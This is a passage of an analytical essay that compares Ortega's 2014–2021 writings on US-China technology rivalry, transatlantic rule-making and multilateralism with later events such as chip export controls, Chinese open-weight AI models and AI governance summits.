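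The rest of his transatlantic agenda was more defensive. The two sides would screen Chinese investment and share intelligence about it, study the risks of Chinese telecommunications equipment together, and develop common security standards for cyberspace. They would also try to get Chinese technology multinationals to list their shares on Western stock exchanges, which required fuller disclosure.

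He wanted both sides to wind down their trade disputes and reform the World Trade Organization (WTO), or at least its dispute settlement system, to suit a digital economy. He suggested that China should lose its developing-country status there. He also advised Western negotiators to stop trying to dismantle China's state-owned companies, because they were essential to its system, and to focus on limiting state aid.

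Ortega cited the EU-US Privacy Shield as a case of rules that work together, and called it a great example of transatlantic cooperation on regulation. EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that do not protect them adequately, and the United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Privacy Shield let American companies receive personal data from the EU if they committed themselves to a set of data protection requirements. A parallel arrangement covered Switzerland. More than 5,000 companies had joined the Privacy Shield by its third annual review in autumn 2019.

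On 16 July 2020, eight days after the Spanish version of the study appeared, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield in the Schrems II case. The judges found that American surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge them in court. The same court had struck down an earlier arrangement, Safe Harbour, in 2015. The Privacy Shield's replacement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, took effect in July 2023, after President Biden signed an executive order that restricted surveillance and created a new body to hear Europeans' complaints.

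The ruling exposed a weakness in this set of interoperable rules, though it does not show that such rules are impossible. The companies could promise to handle data properly, but they could not make promises for American intelligence agencies. Ortega knew that government access to personal data was an open question, because he had noted that the 2019 review was dealing with it.

Like the Cloud Act, the case weakens the contrast he drew with China over state access to data. Even so, the outcome supports part of his view. An Austrian campaigner, Max Schrems, took the matter to court and won, and Washington changed its rules in response. It is hard to imagine a European ruling producing a similar change in Beijing. But the American change rests on an executive order, which a later president can revoke.

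### Would a technology alliance create blocs?

Ortega asked in the study whether competition over 5G, AI and web services could lead the United States, Europe and others to form a technology alliance against China. He answered that it should, provided the alliance did not come at the expense of Europe's own technological development. He considered rule-making the most suitable area for the alliance.

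That condition would be hard to meet. If Europe builds up its own cloud industry, it will take business mainly from American companies, and Ortega expected Europe and the United States to clash over web services. Washington had already used trade agreements with Mexico, Canada and Japan to protect its technology giants from foreign regulators. Ortega urged Americans to see European autonomy as shared responsibility, arguing mainly that the United States needed allies, but that argument may persuade diplomats more easily than companies such as Amazon.

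An alliance against China looks like a bloc, and this is the larger difficulty. In 2019 Ortega rejected the comparison with the Cold War partly because he saw no policy of blocs. Common rules would reduce fragmentation between the United States and Europe but could widen the gap with China. They could also increase the pressure on India, Brazil and other countries to choose sides, which he had warned about.

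Ortega wanted the allies to use their combined weight to bring Chinese practice closer to their own, and he opposed both a full decoupling and Cold War-style export controls. In the paper on AI ethics he added that a transatlantic agreement need not cover everything and had to take account of other countries if it was to become global. On this reading, the alliance is a step towards wider rules. He later described a similar process in taxation, where the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed in June 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, which then needed the approval of the G20 and the OECD.

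I find this reply reasonable, but it depends on China having a reason to change its position. Foreign companies adopted European privacy rules to keep their European customers. The Chinese government has a huge market of its own, and by Ortega's account it had learned from the American measures against Huawei to depend less on others. In his agenda, Ortega writes a good deal about what the allies should demand but very little about what they might offer in return.

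Ortega advises Western governments to stop demanding that China abolish its state-owned companies, because they are essential to the Chinese system. The same reasoning applies to the Communist Party's access to data, which is at least as important to its control. Pressure might still work on narrower matters, such as the security of exported equipment or the testing of AI products for sale abroad, but an agreement on those would be much smaller than the one he had in mind.

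### Multilateralism

Ortega's other answer was to rebuild multilateral governance, rules that many states agree on, usually through bodies such as the UN, the OECD or the G20. In *Multilateralism has lost its way*, a column for the Elcano Royal Institute from summer 2020, he argued that multilateralism was a means and not an end. Following the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, he wrote that countries lacked a shared idea of what they wanted to cooperate for. As an example of the failure, he cited governments racing to stockpile remdesivir, a drug used against COVID-19. The Globalist ran a shorter version of the column on 8 July 2020.

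Ortega described China as building "parallel multilateralism". China was setting up its own mostly regional institutions while trying to shape the existing ones and making bilateral deals through the Belt and Road. He wrote that the UN Security Council had "vanished" because of rivalry among the great powers, and that the G20 had weakened. He thought multilateralism needed American participation and would return in a different form if Biden won the election that November.

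Ortega wanted a new way to govern the internet and AI, which he called "inductive governance". It would involve many more public and private actors, including cities, and give citizens more power. Google and Apple had just provided a common system for many countries' contact-tracing apps, and he wondered whether this was a case of "private multilateralism". The example shows that two companies can make national apps compatible faster than governments can negotiate a treaty. But both companies were American and they set the terms, which is what Europeans who wanted digital sovereignty were complaining about.

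In November 2018, in *A Contract to remedy the web*, Ortega examined a plan for voluntary commitments by Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor. Governments would keep the whole internet available and respect privacy, companies would make access affordable and protect personal data, and citizens would keep discussion civil. About 60 companies had signed up, including Google and Facebook, whose dominance was one of the problems the plan was meant to address. Ortega wrote that enforcing such principles would be much harder than agreeing on good intentions, and he reached the same conclusion about AI ethics 14 months later.

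In June 2021 Ortega tried to give cooperation a firmer basis in shared interests. His column *New global public goods and evils* uses the economists' idea of a public good. One person can use such a good without leaving less for others, and it is practically impossible to exclude anyone from it. Ortega counted the internet as one. But governments and companies can exclude people from the internet. He had himself reported that only 22% of Africans were online in 2018, compared with 80% of Europeans, partly because of the cost. A splinternet is possible because states can decide who connects to what. India, for example, had shut out TikTok and other Chinese apps a year before the column.

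Ortega's "global evils" are problems that no country can solve alone, such as disinformation and ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's computer systems until they receive money. The operator of the Colonial Pipeline in the United States had just faced a demand for US$4 million, and an attack on Spain's social security institute had forced 800 employment offices to suspend services for days. Ortega cited the head of the FBI, who said the attacks tended to come from Russia, and remarked that they did not seem to affect everyone equally. Interests diverge here too, because a government that suffers less, or tolerates the attackers, has less reason to help stop them. Ortega called for new global governance because the G7 and G20 could debate and give impetus "but not decide".

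The most practical suggestion in these columns comes from Shaun Riordan and Mario Torres, whom Ortega quoted in 2020. They propose identifying outcomes that particular states and companies already want and building coalitions around them, so that membership could vary by subject. China might join an agreement on AI product safety but not one on privacy, while Europe could side with Japan on one question and with the United States on another. This fits Ortega's hope for global rules better than a standing alliance against China does, though it would give the allies less leverage.

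In October 2021, in *Wars of the Three Spheres*, Ortega divided the world differently, into a sphere around the United States, another around China and a third around everything digital. He put Europe in the American sphere.

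## How Ortega's forecasts compare with events since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine became the main subject of Ortega's columns in 2022, the year he left the Elcano Royal Institute. On 10 March The Globalist published his column *The New Cold War Era*. It is about Vladimir Putin's war, so its title is not evidence that he had dropped his objection to calling the rivalry with China a cold war.

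Five weeks later, Ortega made a forecast for a specific date. In *That Cold January 20, 2025*, named for the day of the next American presidential inauguration, he described a world where Xi Jinping and even Putin remained powerful, and where American and European interests over Russia and China differed significantly. Xi and Putin were both in power when Donald Trump returned to the White House that day. By May 2025, European countries were trying to rely less on the United States for security technologies, according to Brookings' *Will Donald Trump make European tech great again?* (2025). The column also departs from Ortega's position in October 2021, when he placed Europe in the American sphere.

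Little that he has written since then about technology and the great powers is easy to trace, although he contributes regularly to Política Exterior, Agenda Pública and elDiario.es. His 2023 columns for The Globalist dealt with the editing of human beings and with diasporas. In a column of 18 September in Agenda Pública (2026), he opposed a simple ban on social media for minors. He argued that a ban could push them into less regulated spaces and force adults to prove their age. He preferred graduated restrictions, more responsibility for platforms and safe online spaces for all adolescents. Democracies that required such age checks would also be adding national borders to the internet. But his only forecasts that can be tested against events are still those he made between 2018 and 2021.

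### Chips and computing

Ortega expected American pressure on Chinese technology to outlast Trump's first term, and it did. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Netherlands and Japan later limited exports of some of their own chipmaking equipment. Ortega had said Washington would need allies for this, but he had also called a return to Cold War export controls unrealistic. The new controls covered far fewer products than those imposed on the Soviet bloc, which helps explain why allied governments could accept them.

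He also warned that cutting China off could make it self-sufficient. The Spanish business school IESE similarly argued in *Claves de la carrera mundial hacia la hegemonía en la IA* (2025) that limits on hardware had done more to stimulate Chinese innovation than to block it. The paper appeared just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model that rivalled American ones. DeepSeek's model is good evidence that Chinese engineers can do a lot with limited hardware, but weaker evidence that the limits don't matter, because the same engineers might have done more with better chips.

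Estimates from November 2026 suggest that the limits still matter a great deal. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, the research group Epoch AI compared one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site had only about 7% of the American site's computing capacity. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Epoch AI compared only two sites, so the gap between the two countries could be larger or smaller.

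Chinese chips are nevertheless in commercial use. In December 2026 TechNode reported, in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling a substantial volume of user requests for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. Nothing in the report suggests that Huawei's chips have also taken over training new models, which is a separate and usually more demanding job.

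The longer of Ortega's two timescales for Chinese self-sufficiency, at least ten years, looks more accurate so far. China can now make chips good enough to run a popular AI service, but it cannot make enough of them. Neither forecast addressed how many chips China could make, which has turned out to matter about as much as their quality.

The separation in chips has also produced something close to the diverging standards that Ortega predicted without giving an example. Programmers usually write AI software for Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's own tools, and Huawei has built a rival set. Code written for one must be adapted to run on the other, which takes more work as each side accumulates software. But a trained model is essentially a large file of numbers that engineers can adapt to either chip, so a company in Brazil could use a Chinese model without buying any Chinese hardware.

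### AI models

Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the model and run it on their own computers. This development fits worst with the idea of two separate ecosystems. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives complained that American companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The examples in their report, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

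The chairs were arguing for restrictions, so they had a reason to make the problem look large, and three companies are too few to show market share. Still, these well-known American businesses are choosing technology from the other camp, which their government regards as a rival.

Chinese models have spread further in Asia. Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review, cited by IE University in Madrid, reported in April 2026 that open releases from Chinese laboratories had become the backbone of working AI systems across Southeast and East Asia. Ortega correctly expected the two powers to compete in third countries, but he was thinking of investments by Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, whereas models that are free to download can spread without such investment. Chinese manufacturers have gone further still in robotics, one of the sectors in the Made in China 2025 plan he described in 2017, and shipped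 more than 90% of the world's humanoid robots in 2025.

Open weights also change the kind of dependence that worried Ortega. Washington could cut off ZTE's parts and Huawei's updates, but nobody can recall a model that a company has already downloaded. If the company runs the model on its own servers, its data need not go to China either. The company still depends on the Chinese developer for the next version, and may struggle to tell what the developer has trained into the current one.

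The House chairs want to build up American open models and bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They warn that removing the Chinese models later would take years. European phone operators faced the same problem with Huawei equipment in 2020. If Washington follows this advice, American companies could have to pay to replace working software, and part of the model layer could still divide as Ortega expected.

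Chinese developers have much less access to American AI models than American developers have to Chinese ones, because leading American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. Ortega imagined two ecosystems that closed themselves off in roughly the same way, but the barriers around AI models have been uneven.

### Networks and apps

Ortega wrote in 2014 that the internet could fragment if more governments followed China and Russia. Whether it has done so depends on whether "the internet" means only its technical core or also the apps and websites that run on it. The core consists of the shared systems that assign addresses to each connected network, translate names such as a website's into those addresses, and find routes between them. A government can block thousands of apps and websites without changing these systems.

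Most of the fragmentation so far is of this second kind. Russia, for example, blocked access to WhatsApp and Telegram early in 2026. Many Russians get round such blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer in another country. This works only because Russian networks still exchange traffic with foreign ones under the same addressing system. China's much older and stricter filters work in a similar way.

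Governments can also cut the connection altogether, as Iran did during protests in January 2026. A shutdown is worse for the people affected than any filter, but it doesn't create a second internet with its own technical rules. When the authorities restore the connection, the same addresses work again.

Huawei came closest to challenging the internet's core in 2019, when it proposed a new basic protocol at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that Ortega had written about in 2014. Critics feared that the protocol would make state control easier. The agency did not adopt it. So Ortega was right that Chinese companies would use UN bodies to promote their designs, but both sides still use the older standards.

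TikTok shows another way of dividing a service. India banned the app in 2020. The United States passed a law in 2024 to force a sale or a ban, and in January 2026 TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture in which its Chinese owner, ByteDance, kept a minority stake. Americans still use an app of Chinese origin, but their data is under American supervision. Ortega had foreseen the pressure on TikTok, but this outcome falls between his two ecosystems.

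Ortega's earliest worry, Latin America's dependence on cables through the United States, remains relevant even though the remedy he described has been built. The transatlantic cable, still a plan when he wrote about it in 2014, opened in 2021 and links Brazil directly to Portugal. Yet in November 2026, when leaders at the Ibero-American summit in Madrid had a "digital alliance" among their priorities, the analyst Albert Borràs Rius wrote in Agenda Pública that the Spanish-language digital world still relied on cables, data centres and platforms that outsiders controlled. A second route reduces the danger of interception and failure but doesn't change who owns the services at either end.

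### Common rules

Ortega had hoped that multilateral cooperation would revive if Joe Biden won the 2020 election, and for a while it did. In November 2023 the United States, the EU and China signed a declaration on the risks of AI at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. In September 2024 the United States and the EU signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights. The treaty came close to the common transatlantic basis Ortega had asked for, although it leaves governments much freedom in how they apply it to private companies.

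Trump's return to office reversed the direction. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that China and many European countries supported. In July, Ortega's former institute concluded in *DeepSeek y Trump 2.0* (2025) that the new administration was weakening multilateral work on trustworthy AI and pursuing an industrial strategy without regulation. It also concluded that China was acting more cautiously while consolidating its technological independence, and that Europe was in a fragile position.

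The two powers published AI plans that same month. According to Sur's *La democratización de la IA*, Washington presented AI as a contest with one winner and aimed for unchallenged global dominance, while Beijing called AI "an international public good that benefits humanity" and asked for development that would support poorer countries. Ortega had used similar language about the internet in 2021. Beijing's wording is weak evidence of its conduct, as its support for the G20 principles was in 2019. Ortega had assumed that the United States and Europe would write the rules together and then draw China towards them, but by 2025 China was signing general texts with the Europeans and the United States was staying out.

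In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which all member states can join. A month later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The panel can assess evidence and advise, and the dialogue can bring governments together, but neither can make binding rules. Ortega complained that the G7 and G20 could not make them either.

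The panel gives poorer countries access to expertise that doesn't come from a supplier, which might help those that buy complete AI systems from abroad. Del Castillo (2026) interviewed one of its members, a philosopher of technology, in *El filósofo que asesora a la ONU sobre la IA*. The philosopher thought that the great majority of people would lose out unless governments acted now. He wanted society to take back control from the "tech bros" rather than from AI itself.

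By late 2026 the American position had softened in tone but not much in substance. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* reported that on 19 November the president told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". This leaves room for narrow agreements on particular dangers, but very little for the shared regulation Ortega had in mind.

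Relations with Europe also worsened. According to Brookings, the Trump administration threatened Europe with tariffs over EU technology rules, which it accused of holding back American companies. Oliver (2025), in *El reto de la soberanía tecnológica*, described Europe as almost completely dependent on the United States for digital technology. She added that plans to reduce this dependence were losing political priority to defence and the war in Ukraine. Ortega had expected such friction over cloud services, but his agenda relied on the American government seeing European autonomy as a way to share responsibility.

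Washington has nevertheless built a technology alliance. Esade's *Tecnología, geopolítica y soberanía* discusses Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI and secure supply chains whose members align their export controls. Ortega had thought rule-making would be the best basis for an alliance, but securing supplies has proved an easier one, since a government that dislikes regulation can still want reliable chips and minerals.

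### Two camps or many?

The economist Helena Malikova and the AI researcher Joanna Bryson questioned the idea of a two-sided contest in *Is There an AI Cold War?* (2021). They examined two measures that believers in such a contest often use, international AI patents and the stock-market value of the companies that hold them. They did not find a world with only two important powers on either measure, although both should have favoured the two supposed champions. They also worried that people could use talk of a cold war to argue against regulating AI.

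Ortega had anticipated part of this. He described Europe as a contestant in 2018 and rejected the cold war comparison in 2019. But in 2020 he quoted the phrase "a two-horse race" with approval and called Europe the battleground, and the evidence from patents and share prices counts against that view. Those measures are a weaker guide to who can build the most capable AI models, where the United States and China are now well ahead of everyone else. For chips, even Ortega's own evidence contradicts the two-sided picture, because both countries depend on Taiwanese manufacturers.

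Some scholars also dispute the assumption that a rising power and a dominant one are likely to go to war, which the political scientist Graham Allison called the "Thucydides trap". Critics reviewed by He and Heeks found flaws in how Allison chose his historical cases. Ortega's argument doesn't depend on the trap, because his preferred term, "interdependent rivalry", allows for a long contest without a war.

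Enrique Dans, who teaches innovation at IE University, goes further than Bryson and Malikova. In a January column, Dans (2026) argued that the geopolitics of technology is no longer about the United States against China, or about which of them a country sides with. He thinks that power rather than ideology explains events, and that dependence on anyone is a weakness. Europe, he argues, should therefore stop believing that regulation is enough and invest in its own computing, energy and digital infrastructure.

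Canada's behaviour supports Dans. La Nación's *La nueva disputa por el poder global* (2026) reports that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said at Davos that month that his country would not let itself be caught between powers seeking hegemony. Ortega had wondered in 2019 about a digital non-aligned movement, but he was thinking of countries under pressure from both sides, and Canada is one of Washington's closest allies. Ortega's columns on India's app ban and on economic patriotism contain much of the material for Dans's account, but he treated these cases as complications in a world that still had two centres. The two men disagree outright about ideology, since Ortega had come to think by October 2020 that it did play a role.

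Selective decoupling has become a common description of events. Torreblanca (2026), in *Power, Geopolitics, Sovereignty and Technology*, a paper for the Spanish defence ministry's strategic studies institute, links the US-China contest to selective decoupling and the formation of technological blocs. Ortega took much the same view in 2020, but Torreblanca is clearer about what Europe should want from decoupling. In a July 2026 interview with Agenda Pública, he said that sovereignty would mean controlling the process without trying to make everything at home, and he suggested working with other countries that have the same problem. Like Ortega, he left open which layers matter most.

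In 2025, Stephen Weymouth, a political economist at Georgetown University, described governments forming "techno-blocs" outside multilateral bodies in response to the power of private firms. Ortega's reservations only partly cover this explanation. In his main account, the rivalry between two states drives the split, and companies are mostly its instruments or victims. If Weymouth is right, governments would have a reason to form blocs even without that rivalry, because they would still depend on a few companies for essential services.

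Ortega noticed corporate power, and in October 2021 he gave everything digital its own sphere, but he never treated corporate power as a cause of the division between countries. It would explain better than the US-China rivalry does why European governments now want to depend less on American companies as well as Chinese ones.
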